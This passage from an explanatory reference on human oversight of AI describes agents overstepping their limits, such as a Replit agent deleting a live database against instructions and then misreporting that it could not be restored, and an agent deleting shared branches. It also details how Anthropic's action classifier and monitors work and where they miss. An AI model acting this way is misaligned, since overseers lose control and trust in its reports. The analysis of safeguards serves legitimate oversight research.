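Other safeguards assume that some bad changes will get through and limit the damage. The simplest is to restrict permissions. If an agent doesn't have permission to delete a live environment, it can't do so even if it decides to. Somebody still has to set the permissions correctly, and Amazon says the December failure happened because they were set incorrectly. But a specialist can check permissions in advance, without a queue of pull requests waiting, while the senior in the example has to judge 40 changes every week.

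A company can also release a change in stages and have software reverse it automatically if something goes wrong. The online shop might send a new version to 1% of its customers while software monitors failed payments and restores the old version if failures jump. A fault that stops all payments for ten minutes among 1% of customers causes 1/3,600 of the disruption of a fault that stops all customers' payments for six hours.

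The longer price lookup could still get through if the shop tested it on a quiet morning. Payments would work normally, the shop would release the change to everyone, and it would fail on the next busy evening. Software can also reverse a release automatically only if there is a symptom it can measure. A 2% error in prices might not set off any alarm, and restoring the old code would not recover deleted data or refund customers. Senior review is most valuable for these faults, so it makes sense to reserve it for changes that are hard to reverse or whose effects are hard to measure.

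Such limits would have been a better safeguard against both disputed outages than senior sign-off. Amazon says that in one case its systems let an engineer's error spread too far, and that in the other the access controls were wrong. Limits like these are harder to apply outside software. A bank can cap the size of the loans that a junior analyst may decide alone, but it can't test a loan refusal on a small scale first, as a software company can with a code change.

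### Where future seniors come from

Senior engineers know how a checkout system can fail, partly because they have spent years building and repairing such systems. As in accounting, juniors who hand that work to AI may never learn to review it, and the company could eventually run short of senior engineers.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects learning in a single session. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

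The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, and on average they scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a future reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less, so the trial mainly shows what happens when experienced programmers use an unfamiliar tool. The group without AI did better on average at every level of experience, but four people are too few to say much about beginners.

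How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
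| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher on the quiz. The extra time looks worthwhile for an employer, but the groups are tiny and, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the participants chose their own way of working. Stronger or more curious programmers may be more likely to ask for explanations, and might have done well anyway.

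Other trials found average effects in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. It also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help harmed later unaided work. In both, people who used AI for explanations or hints did better afterwards than those who had it produce the answer. This comparison has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, but the agreement across studies makes it more plausible that the way people use AI matters.

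A company could therefore ask a junior to explain each important change, without AI, before a senior approves it. This would show the senior whether anyone understood the change, and give the junior a reason to learn how it works. Juniors also learn when a reviewing senior explains what is wrong with their code. Both take the senior's time, and at the company studied by He and colleagues, about four in five pull requests were already going through without a written comment from a human reviewer.

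## Approving the actions of AI agents at AI laboratories

A reviewer of a pull request sees code that an AI tool has already written. An AI *agent*, which can run commands and change files by itself, also needs supervision while it works, since a later review can't bring back data that the agent has deleted. The laboratories that build these agents were among the first to use them widely. Two of these laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published figures on how people supervise agents.

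### How permission prompts work

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The prompt shows the proposed action, such as a command to delete a folder, and the user approves or refuses it. If the user approves, the agent can take that action with whatever access it has to the user's files and the company's servers. The same person sets the task and approves the steps, so she is both operator and signatory.

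Judging a single step can be hard even when the task is simple. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. To refuse the command, she would have to notice that it applied to the server and know that her colleagues might still need the branches.

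The agent can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan is probably easier to judge because it describes what the agent will do, and users know what they want. But users also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers.

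A good plan can still contain a bad step. For example, an agent that plans to "remove the unused records" may select the wrong records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An agent can also take 50 steps that are each harmless but together lead to something nobody wanted.

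### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic first reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the share at 97%. The company suspects *approval fatigue*, in which people who have to approve actions repeatedly stop paying close attention to them. The approval rate alone can't prove this, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if few commands were dangerous.

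Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated screening system blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

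The testers got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But 17% is already very low, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. A developer whose own database is at risk might do better, although real dangers are often less obvious than the ones in this test.

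The testers also added almost nothing to the automated system, refusing only six of the 116 commands that it missed. If every command had needed approval from both, the detection rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't say whether stopping those six would have justified blocking the harmless ones.

Data from real work point the same way but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated screening. Users had chosen their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval because they worked on riskier systems. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

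Many users had already turned off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

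Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per *turn*, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who have become complacent could produce the same figures. A new user can refuse a step at the prompt, while someone who has turned prompts off can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be replacing refusals.

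Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more human input however closely they watched. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

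The people with 750 sessions are also unusual because they had all signed up within the previous five months, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. They may have been more skilled or more trusting than other users from the start. Following the same people over time would show whether their behaviour changed.

To tell monitoring from complacency, Anthropic would also need to know which turns contained mistakes. Suppose two users each complete 1,000 turns, 50 of which contain a serious mistake, and each interrupts 90 turns. One stops 40 of the mistakes and the other stops five. Both interrupt 9% of their turns, but the first catches 80% of the mistakes and the second catches 10%, about what random interruptions would catch.

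The timing of interruptions also matters, but Anthropic's data don't distinguish between stopping an agent ten seconds before it deletes a database and stopping it ten seconds after. Monitoring can replace approval when the user can undo a mistake, but an irreversible action needs a check beforehand. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. A tool that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt people far less.

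In the same sample, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. The agents partly made up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty, so it won't ask before making a confident mistake.

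### Staff working outside their expertise

Anthropic's engineers describe how their trust in the agent grew. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. Between February and August, the longest run of actions without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2.

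One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed even on their daily commute. Similarly, they had first asked Claude to write SQL, a database language they didn't know, and only later Python, which they knew, so they began with the work they were least able to check.

Others reported completing whole projects outside their field. A backend engineer, who normally works on the parts of a program that users don't see, built a complex user interface by going back and forth with Claude. The designers were surprised, and the engineer told them Claude had done it. Another employee, who didn't know the standard tools well, relied on Claude for infrastructure problems.

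Whether it is safe to approve an AI agent's work depends on how easy the result is to check. Several engineers said they delegate work when checking it takes much less effort than doing it. A backend engineer can click through an interface and see whether the buttons work, but can't tell by looking whether the page exposes customers' data. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like one from a talented but inexperienced colleague. Someone less experienced than that engineer might well have approved it.

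The study calls the longer-term difficulty a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. The Polish endoscopists may have lost some of their skills in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. A senior engineer at Anthropic said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by programming "the hard way".

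The staff disagreed about how much this matters. Some deliberately solve problems without Claude to keep their skills. One admitted to losing skills but expected they could come back if needed. Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills, so the study is evidence that staff worry about supervision, not that their supervision has become worse. The answers weren't anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

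### What knowledge of the field adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a larger study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, gives some idea of how much an inexperienced operator can do with an agent. In an average session, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow counts as an expert.

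Anthropic called a session a *verified success* if the user seemed to achieve their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. The rates below compare users doing similar work.

| Outcome | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
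| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, moderately experienced readers resisted wrong advice only slightly better than beginners. The results may differ because the researchers measured different skills. A working knowledge of the field might be enough to steer an agent to a result that passes its tests, but learning to catch a plausible error may take much longer.

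People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs, so knowing the problem seemed to matter more than being a programmer. But the expertise ratings are somewhat circular, because Claude based them partly on who corrected whom, and a session that goes badly can make anyone look like a novice. The study also can't show whether the successful code was safe to use.

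A failure in July 2025 shows what can happen when someone who isn't an engineer directs an agent on a live system. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with an agent from Replit. By his public account, the agent deleted the application's live database although he had told it to make no more changes. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

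Lemkin knew what he wanted and had told the agent, but an instruction doesn't remove an agent's ability to act. An experienced engineer would probably have let the agent work on a copy of the database, and would have checked for backups instead of relying on the agent's account of the damage. But experience doesn't guarantee these precautions. Professional engineers were running the agent in Amazon's December 2025 outage, and that agent also had more access than it should have had. Separating the databases protects both novices and experts, and doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

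### Supervision across a laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents ran on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

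Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, too many for people to approve one by one. At five seconds each, reviewing them within a month would take nearly 8,700 people working full-time. Instead, an automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Since it blocks so few, it can't be raising many false alarms, but we can't tell from this how much it misses.

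A second system looks for problems after agents have acted. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human. That is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if the worst cases are among the 50. To find out, people would need to read a random sample of the other flagged transcripts and some that the system never flagged. Staff also supervise the agents they run themselves, so the 50 cases aren't the only human checks.

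OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over the preceding six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

This suggests that the agents often needed help with longer tasks. The figure is less informative about oversight because it excludes failed tasks, which would usually include those where an agent went wrong and nobody stepped in. An intervention could also be a new instruction rather than a correction. A better measure of oversight would be the share of tasks with a serious mistake in which a person noticed the mistake in time.

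All these figures are self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and that Anthropic built its measure from internal work records, including Slack messages. Both companies have reasons to want their agents to look capable and well supervised. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which could let them check the numbers.

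### Automated screening in place of prompts

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automated screening the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. The system allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. A classifier, also a Claude model, screens the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it. When it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

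Anthropic has published several tests of the classifier. The first three rows come from an earlier version than the last.

| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | not measured | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% | not measured |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | not measured |
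| Commands that the paid testers saw | 1,053 | 11% | not reported |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work has not authorised it to overwrite the work's history.

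The classifier makes a quick check, then runs a second check on whatever the first one flags. Anthropic could have made the system stricter by using the quick check alone. That would miss only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it would wrongly block 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions, compared with 40 when both checks are used. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. A wrongly blocked action usually causes a short delay, while a missed one can destroy a database, so a company with fragile systems might prefer the stricter setting.

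This supports the objection that screening only moves the judgement from one machine to another. Pik (2026), writing for the security company Backslash, accepts that a model guarding another model is better than a tired human, but argues that a safeguard that is not certain to work also needs fixed controls that don't depend on a model's judgement. His company has a commercial interest in security, but the Replit deletion supports his argument.

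The agent and the classifier may also make the same mistakes, since both are Claude models. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier should make their errors less alike, but not independent. The vendor wrote the default rules and chose how many misses to accept, so it gains some of the real authority that the user had when she approved each step. Users can add their own rules, but someone who couldn't judge the prompts may not know which to add.

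How much is lost by replacing personal review with automated screening depends on how carefully the user reviewed actions before. Anthropic concedes that automated screening is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' results suggest that few people check that carefully, at least when their own work isn't at stake.

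Screening could also give users more reason to read the remaining prompts carefully. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A user who reviews every action would see one dangerous action per 1,000 prompts on average. A classifier with the published error rates, which misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, would stop 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. If it sent these to the user instead, she would have fewer than 500 prompts to read, and about one in six would concern a real danger. She would still need enough knowledge to tell the dangerous actions from the harmless ones, and the other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

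## Checklists, forced second looks and planted errors

Automated screening leaves people with fewer decisions to review. Other measures try to make each review better, for example by reminding people what to check or making it harder to agree without thinking. The most familiar of these is the checklist, and the best-studied checklist for consequential work is the one surgical teams use.

### The surgical safety checklist

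The World Health Organization introduced its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Many items are facts the team can check on the spot, such as the patient's identity or whether the patient received the antibiotic in the past hour. Others make people talk to each other. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes the steps that could go wrong.

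Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Thousands of hospitals then adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

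### Why the results differ

Ontario had less room for improvement, because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in the eight hospitals after it. Much of that gap comes from the kind of surgery, since 61% of the Ontario operations were day cases, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. But easier operations can't fully explain Ontario's smaller improvement. In Urbach and colleagues' separate analysis of inpatients, the death rate started at 1.71%, slightly above the 1.5% in the earlier study, and fell only to 1.58%.

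Ontario hospitals' better habits before the checklist may explain more. At one of the eight hospitals, in a low- or middle-income country, nobody had been counting sponges after operations, and only 30% of patients got their antibiotics properly. With the checklist, teams counted sponges in 92% of operations and gave antibiotics properly in 96%. Surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Few Ontario hospitals can have had gaps that large. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

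The first study's design may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, the staff knew about the study, and the researchers told local leaders where their hospital was weak before the checklist arrived. At one site, teams carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist arrived, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication might have caused this, but so might chance or the extra care people take when they know somebody is measuring their work.

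*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports stronger evidence from a trial that randomised the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team used all three parts. The fall was still 7.5 percentage points when the analysis included the 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of the checklist. The mix of operations changed during the trial, with many more in orthopaedics, but the reduction remained after adjustment for this. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant.

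So the checklist can probably reduce complications, but its effect on deaths is less certain. Ontario's result doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the plausible range for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

The remaining explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals there reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. But Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote in an editorial that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. He cited a British study in which observers found that teams complied with the checks before surgery 55% of the time and the checks after surgery 9% of the time.

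Leape also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear. The first study is some evidence against this, because it started collecting data in the first week of use. His main point is plausible, but Urbach and colleagues had only the hospitals' own reports, so nobody can say how often Ontario's teams stopped and went through the items.

### How a tick becomes nominal

Video can show whether staff carried out a check or only recorded it. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues watched recordings of 45 operations in one operating room in Copenhagen. The department's version of the checklist had 28 items, and a nurse ticked them off on a computer.

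| Part of the checklist | Items completed on video | Items ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 40% | 80% |
| Before the incision | 47% | 95% |
| Before the patient leaves | 57% | 92% |
| Overall | 47% | 89% |

Nearly half the ticks were for items that nobody had discussed at the right time, even assuming that every item the team completed also got a tick. In at least six operations, the record showed a final round of checks that the researchers could not find on the video. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so staff may have checked some of the others silently, but saying the items aloud is part of how the checklist works. The staff had also consented to the recording, which should, if anything, have made them more careful.

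Ticking a box takes a nurse the same effort whether or not the check took place, and nothing happens if the tick is false. Hospitals in Ontario also had to publish how often they used the checklist. A low rate would have embarrassed a hospital, and nobody would have noticed a false tick. A tick has the same weakness as a nominal sign-off, because the record is the same whether or not anybody looked at the patient.

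Comparing patients with full and partial checklists doesn't solve this. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which the odds of death fell sharply only among patients whose teams had completed every item. But a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip items, so the patients' higher risk of death may have caused the incomplete checklists.

If the bank adds a box marked "AI output checked", the analyst will probably tick it on every file. A more specific box, such as "cash flow is plausible", may not help much either. A surgical checklist stops the team from forgetting the sponge count, but they already know what it is and why it matters. An analyst who doesn't know lending never learned how to judge whether cash flow is plausible, so the box can't serve as a reminder.

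### Making people think before they agree

Other measures change when people see the advice. The bank could make the analyst write down her own recommendation first, make her wait before the draft appears, or show it only if she asks. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions* because they force a person to think about the case when agreeing would be easiest.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment comparing measures of this kind with the more usual approach of explaining the AI's advice. The forcing measures significantly reduced *overreliance* (accepting wrong advice) but were less popular. People tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less, so a vendor that chooses its design by customer satisfaction may choose a worse one.

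The measures were most helpful to people who scored high on Need for Cognition, a personality scale that roughly measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored low gained least. At the bank, a curious analyst might use the blank form to work through the accounts, while a colleague who wants to finish the pile might type "refuse, weak sales" and open the draft. The scale doesn't measure expertise, so the experiment can't show whether inexperienced operators would gain more or less than experts.

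These methods also add different amounts of time. Suppose that a proper assessment takes 12 minutes and reading the AI's draft takes two. For 40 files, judging first adds eight hours, a full working day. A 30-second delay adds only 20 minutes, but the analyst can spend it thinking about something else. Advice on request adds almost no time, but people may not ask when they need it, as happened with the first version of Penda's tool.

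Judging first also leaves a record of what the person thought before the advice arrived. If the bank later learns how the loans turned out, it can count how often the AI corrected the analyst and how often she gave up a right answer to follow it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the method partly because it creates this audit trail.

Judging first doesn't make people immune to bad advice. Doctors using the dermatology assistant CORA gave their own answer first, and some still gave up right answers when CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell how many more right answers the doctors would otherwise have lost. The accuracy ratings in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial were a milder intervention, since they didn't force doctors to commit to an answer.

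Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users of AI agents questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. This seems more useful than a second "are you sure?" button, since the user has to name something that she or a colleague could check. But their position paper draws on earlier research, and they did not test the questions on people supervising agents. If users saw hundreds of these prompts a day, they would probably start pasting in the same answer.

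### Planted errors

Airport screeners face a similar but more extreme problem, because hardly any bag contains a weapon. In *threat image projection*, software occasionally adds a fake gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. It then displays a message telling the screener that the threat they flagged was fake, or showing them what they missed.

The false images give screeners regular practice at finding something. In laboratory searches, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. With the false images, screeners see targets more often. The airport can also measure each screener's detection rate, which real weapons are too rare to allow, and screeners get feedback within seconds. Without planted errors, a loan officer might wait years to learn that an approval was a mistake.

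The bank could do the same by putting a wrong figure into one AI draft in every 50. If the AI system errs in 1% of files, 1,000 files contain 10 real errors. With 20 planted errors added, the reviewer would meet an error about every 33 files instead of every 100.

But 20 planted errors are too few to estimate one person's detection rate precisely. The table gives the 95% range for her true rate, assuming the errors are equally hard to catch.

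| Caught out of 20 | Measured detection rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 27–73% |
| 14 | 70% | 46–88% |
| 18 | 90% | 68–99% |

A reviewer who catches 14 may have a true catch rate anywhere from below 50% to nearly 90%. If the bank sets 14 as the pass mark, someone whose true rate is 60% will pass a quarter of the time, and someone whose true rate is 80% will fail about 9% of the time. The bank shouldn't dismiss or promote anyone based on this score.

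More planted errors would give a more precise estimate, but the results take time to collect. At 40 files a day and one planted error in 50 files, the bank needs 25 working days to collect 20 results. Collecting 80 takes about five months, and if she catches 56 of them, the plausible range is still 59–80%. Her skill may also have changed in the meantime. Pooling results across reviewers is quicker. Ten reviewers produce 200 results in the same 25 days, and a group rate of 70% would then have a range of about 63–76%. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands pooled results in this way. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the test gave a fairly precise rate for the group but almost no information about any individual.

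Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence of a problem, because even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses one in five. Three misses in a row are stronger evidence, because the same reviewer would have less than a 1% chance of missing any given three. Giving someone a break after one miss would do little harm, but retraining should wait for more misses.

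The rate also applies only to the kinds of error that the bank plants. Hastily invented errors will probably be wrong totals and misplaced decimal points, which reviewers may get very good at finding. It would be better to reuse the AI system's real mistakes, such as treating a temporary closure as a collapse in sales. The bank must also track false overrides, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get the best score.

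Planted errors can also be dangerous, so the software must stop them before they reach a customer, even when the reviewer approves them. In a clinic, wrong advice planted in a live visit could harm the patient before anyone corrects it, so it is safer to plant errors in old cases. Reviewers might also dismiss a real error as "probably another test". The usual solution is to have them treat every error they find as real until the software identifies it as a test.

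Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge staff performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim at it. The same objection applies to the other signs they propose tracking, such as whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Tracking these signs takes less effort than planting errors, but it can't show whether the reviewer would have caught a mistake.

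### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%.

Two reviewers' misses usually aren't independent, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the AI system's errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 95% of them. The other half are persuasive and each reviewer catches only 25%. Each reviewer still catches 60% on average, but both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the obvious errors and 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the persuasive ones. Overall, they both miss about 28% of the errors, so together they catch only about 72%.

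In general, if m is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error, and the two reviewers are equally good and don't influence each other, the share that both miss is

(average of m)² + the variance of m.

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second measures how much the errors vary in difficulty. In the example, this second term is 12.25%, which accounts for the whole gap between 16% and 28%.

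Showing both reviewers the same AI draft probably increases the variance, because a fluent wrong explanation can mislead both in the same way. The reviewers also influence each other, which adds to the problem. The second may relax because the first has approved the file, and the first may relax because somebody else will check it. The second may also repeat the first's reasoning, as in van Terheyden's appeal.

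Anthropic's experiment suggests that even a person and an AI classifier tend to miss the same things. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the dangerous commands that the classifier let through, instead of six.

A more independent check starts from the source documents. The second reviewer gets the bakery's accounts without the AI's draft or the first reviewer's verdict and writes her own recommendation, which somebody then compares with the first reviewer's. This doesn't remove every shared error. If the accounts don't mention the refit, both reviewers may mistake its effects for failing sales. Each check also requires a second full assessment, and a third person may have to settle disagreements. The bank could reserve these checks for its largest loans and a random sample of the others.

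Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from the approval. A second reader with a quota of completed files has a reason to agree with the first, even if she works independently.

### A sample checklist for an inexperienced operator

The loan analyst's checklist below is original to this reference and untested. Each item requires her to provide something another person can verify, rather than tick a box. If she can't, the file goes to someone who knows lending.

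| Step | What the analyst must record | When she must escalate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the AI's draft, make a recommendation. | Her recommendation and the main fact behind it | She can't name a fact |
| 2. Compare the documents in the file with those the AI received. | A list of both | A document is missing or unreadable |
| 3. Trace the three figures that matter most to the draft. | The page and line of each in the original accounts | A figure doesn't match or has no source |
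| 4. Explain the largest change in sales from one year to the next. | A document or a note of a call to the customer | The only explanation comes from the AI |
| 5. Name one fact that would reverse the recommendation, and look for it. | The fact, and where she looked | She can't think of one, or can't find out whether it is true |
| 6. Compare the draft with her answer to step 1. | Any change of mind, and the new fact that caused it | The two disagree and no new fact settles it |
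| 7. Work out what a mistake would cost. | The size of the loan and how long the bank has to correct an error | The loan is above her limit, or the bank couldn't undo the decision |

On the bakery's file, step 4 would have required the analyst to find out why sales fell, and a phone call would probably have revealed the two-month refit. She wouldn't have needed to know beforehand that a temporary closure can make a business look as if it's failing.

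She could still invent a phone call, just as a nurse can tick an item that nobody discussed. But the manager can open the accounts at the page she cites or, for one file in 20, ring a business such as the bakery. He also needs time for the files she escalates. If she escalates a quarter of his 40 files and each takes 12 minutes, they will take two hours of his afternoon. The checklist will fail if he has to approve those files as quickly as the rest.

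## What the law requires of the person who signs

The bank could adopt that checklist voluntarily, but laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California also set conditions for human review. Most of the duties fall on the organisation, which must choose a suitable reviewer or show that a person really took part. The laws differ in how much the reviewer must know, what she must look at and who must prove that she did. None of the laws compared here sets a minimum time per case.

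### Competence under the EU AI Act

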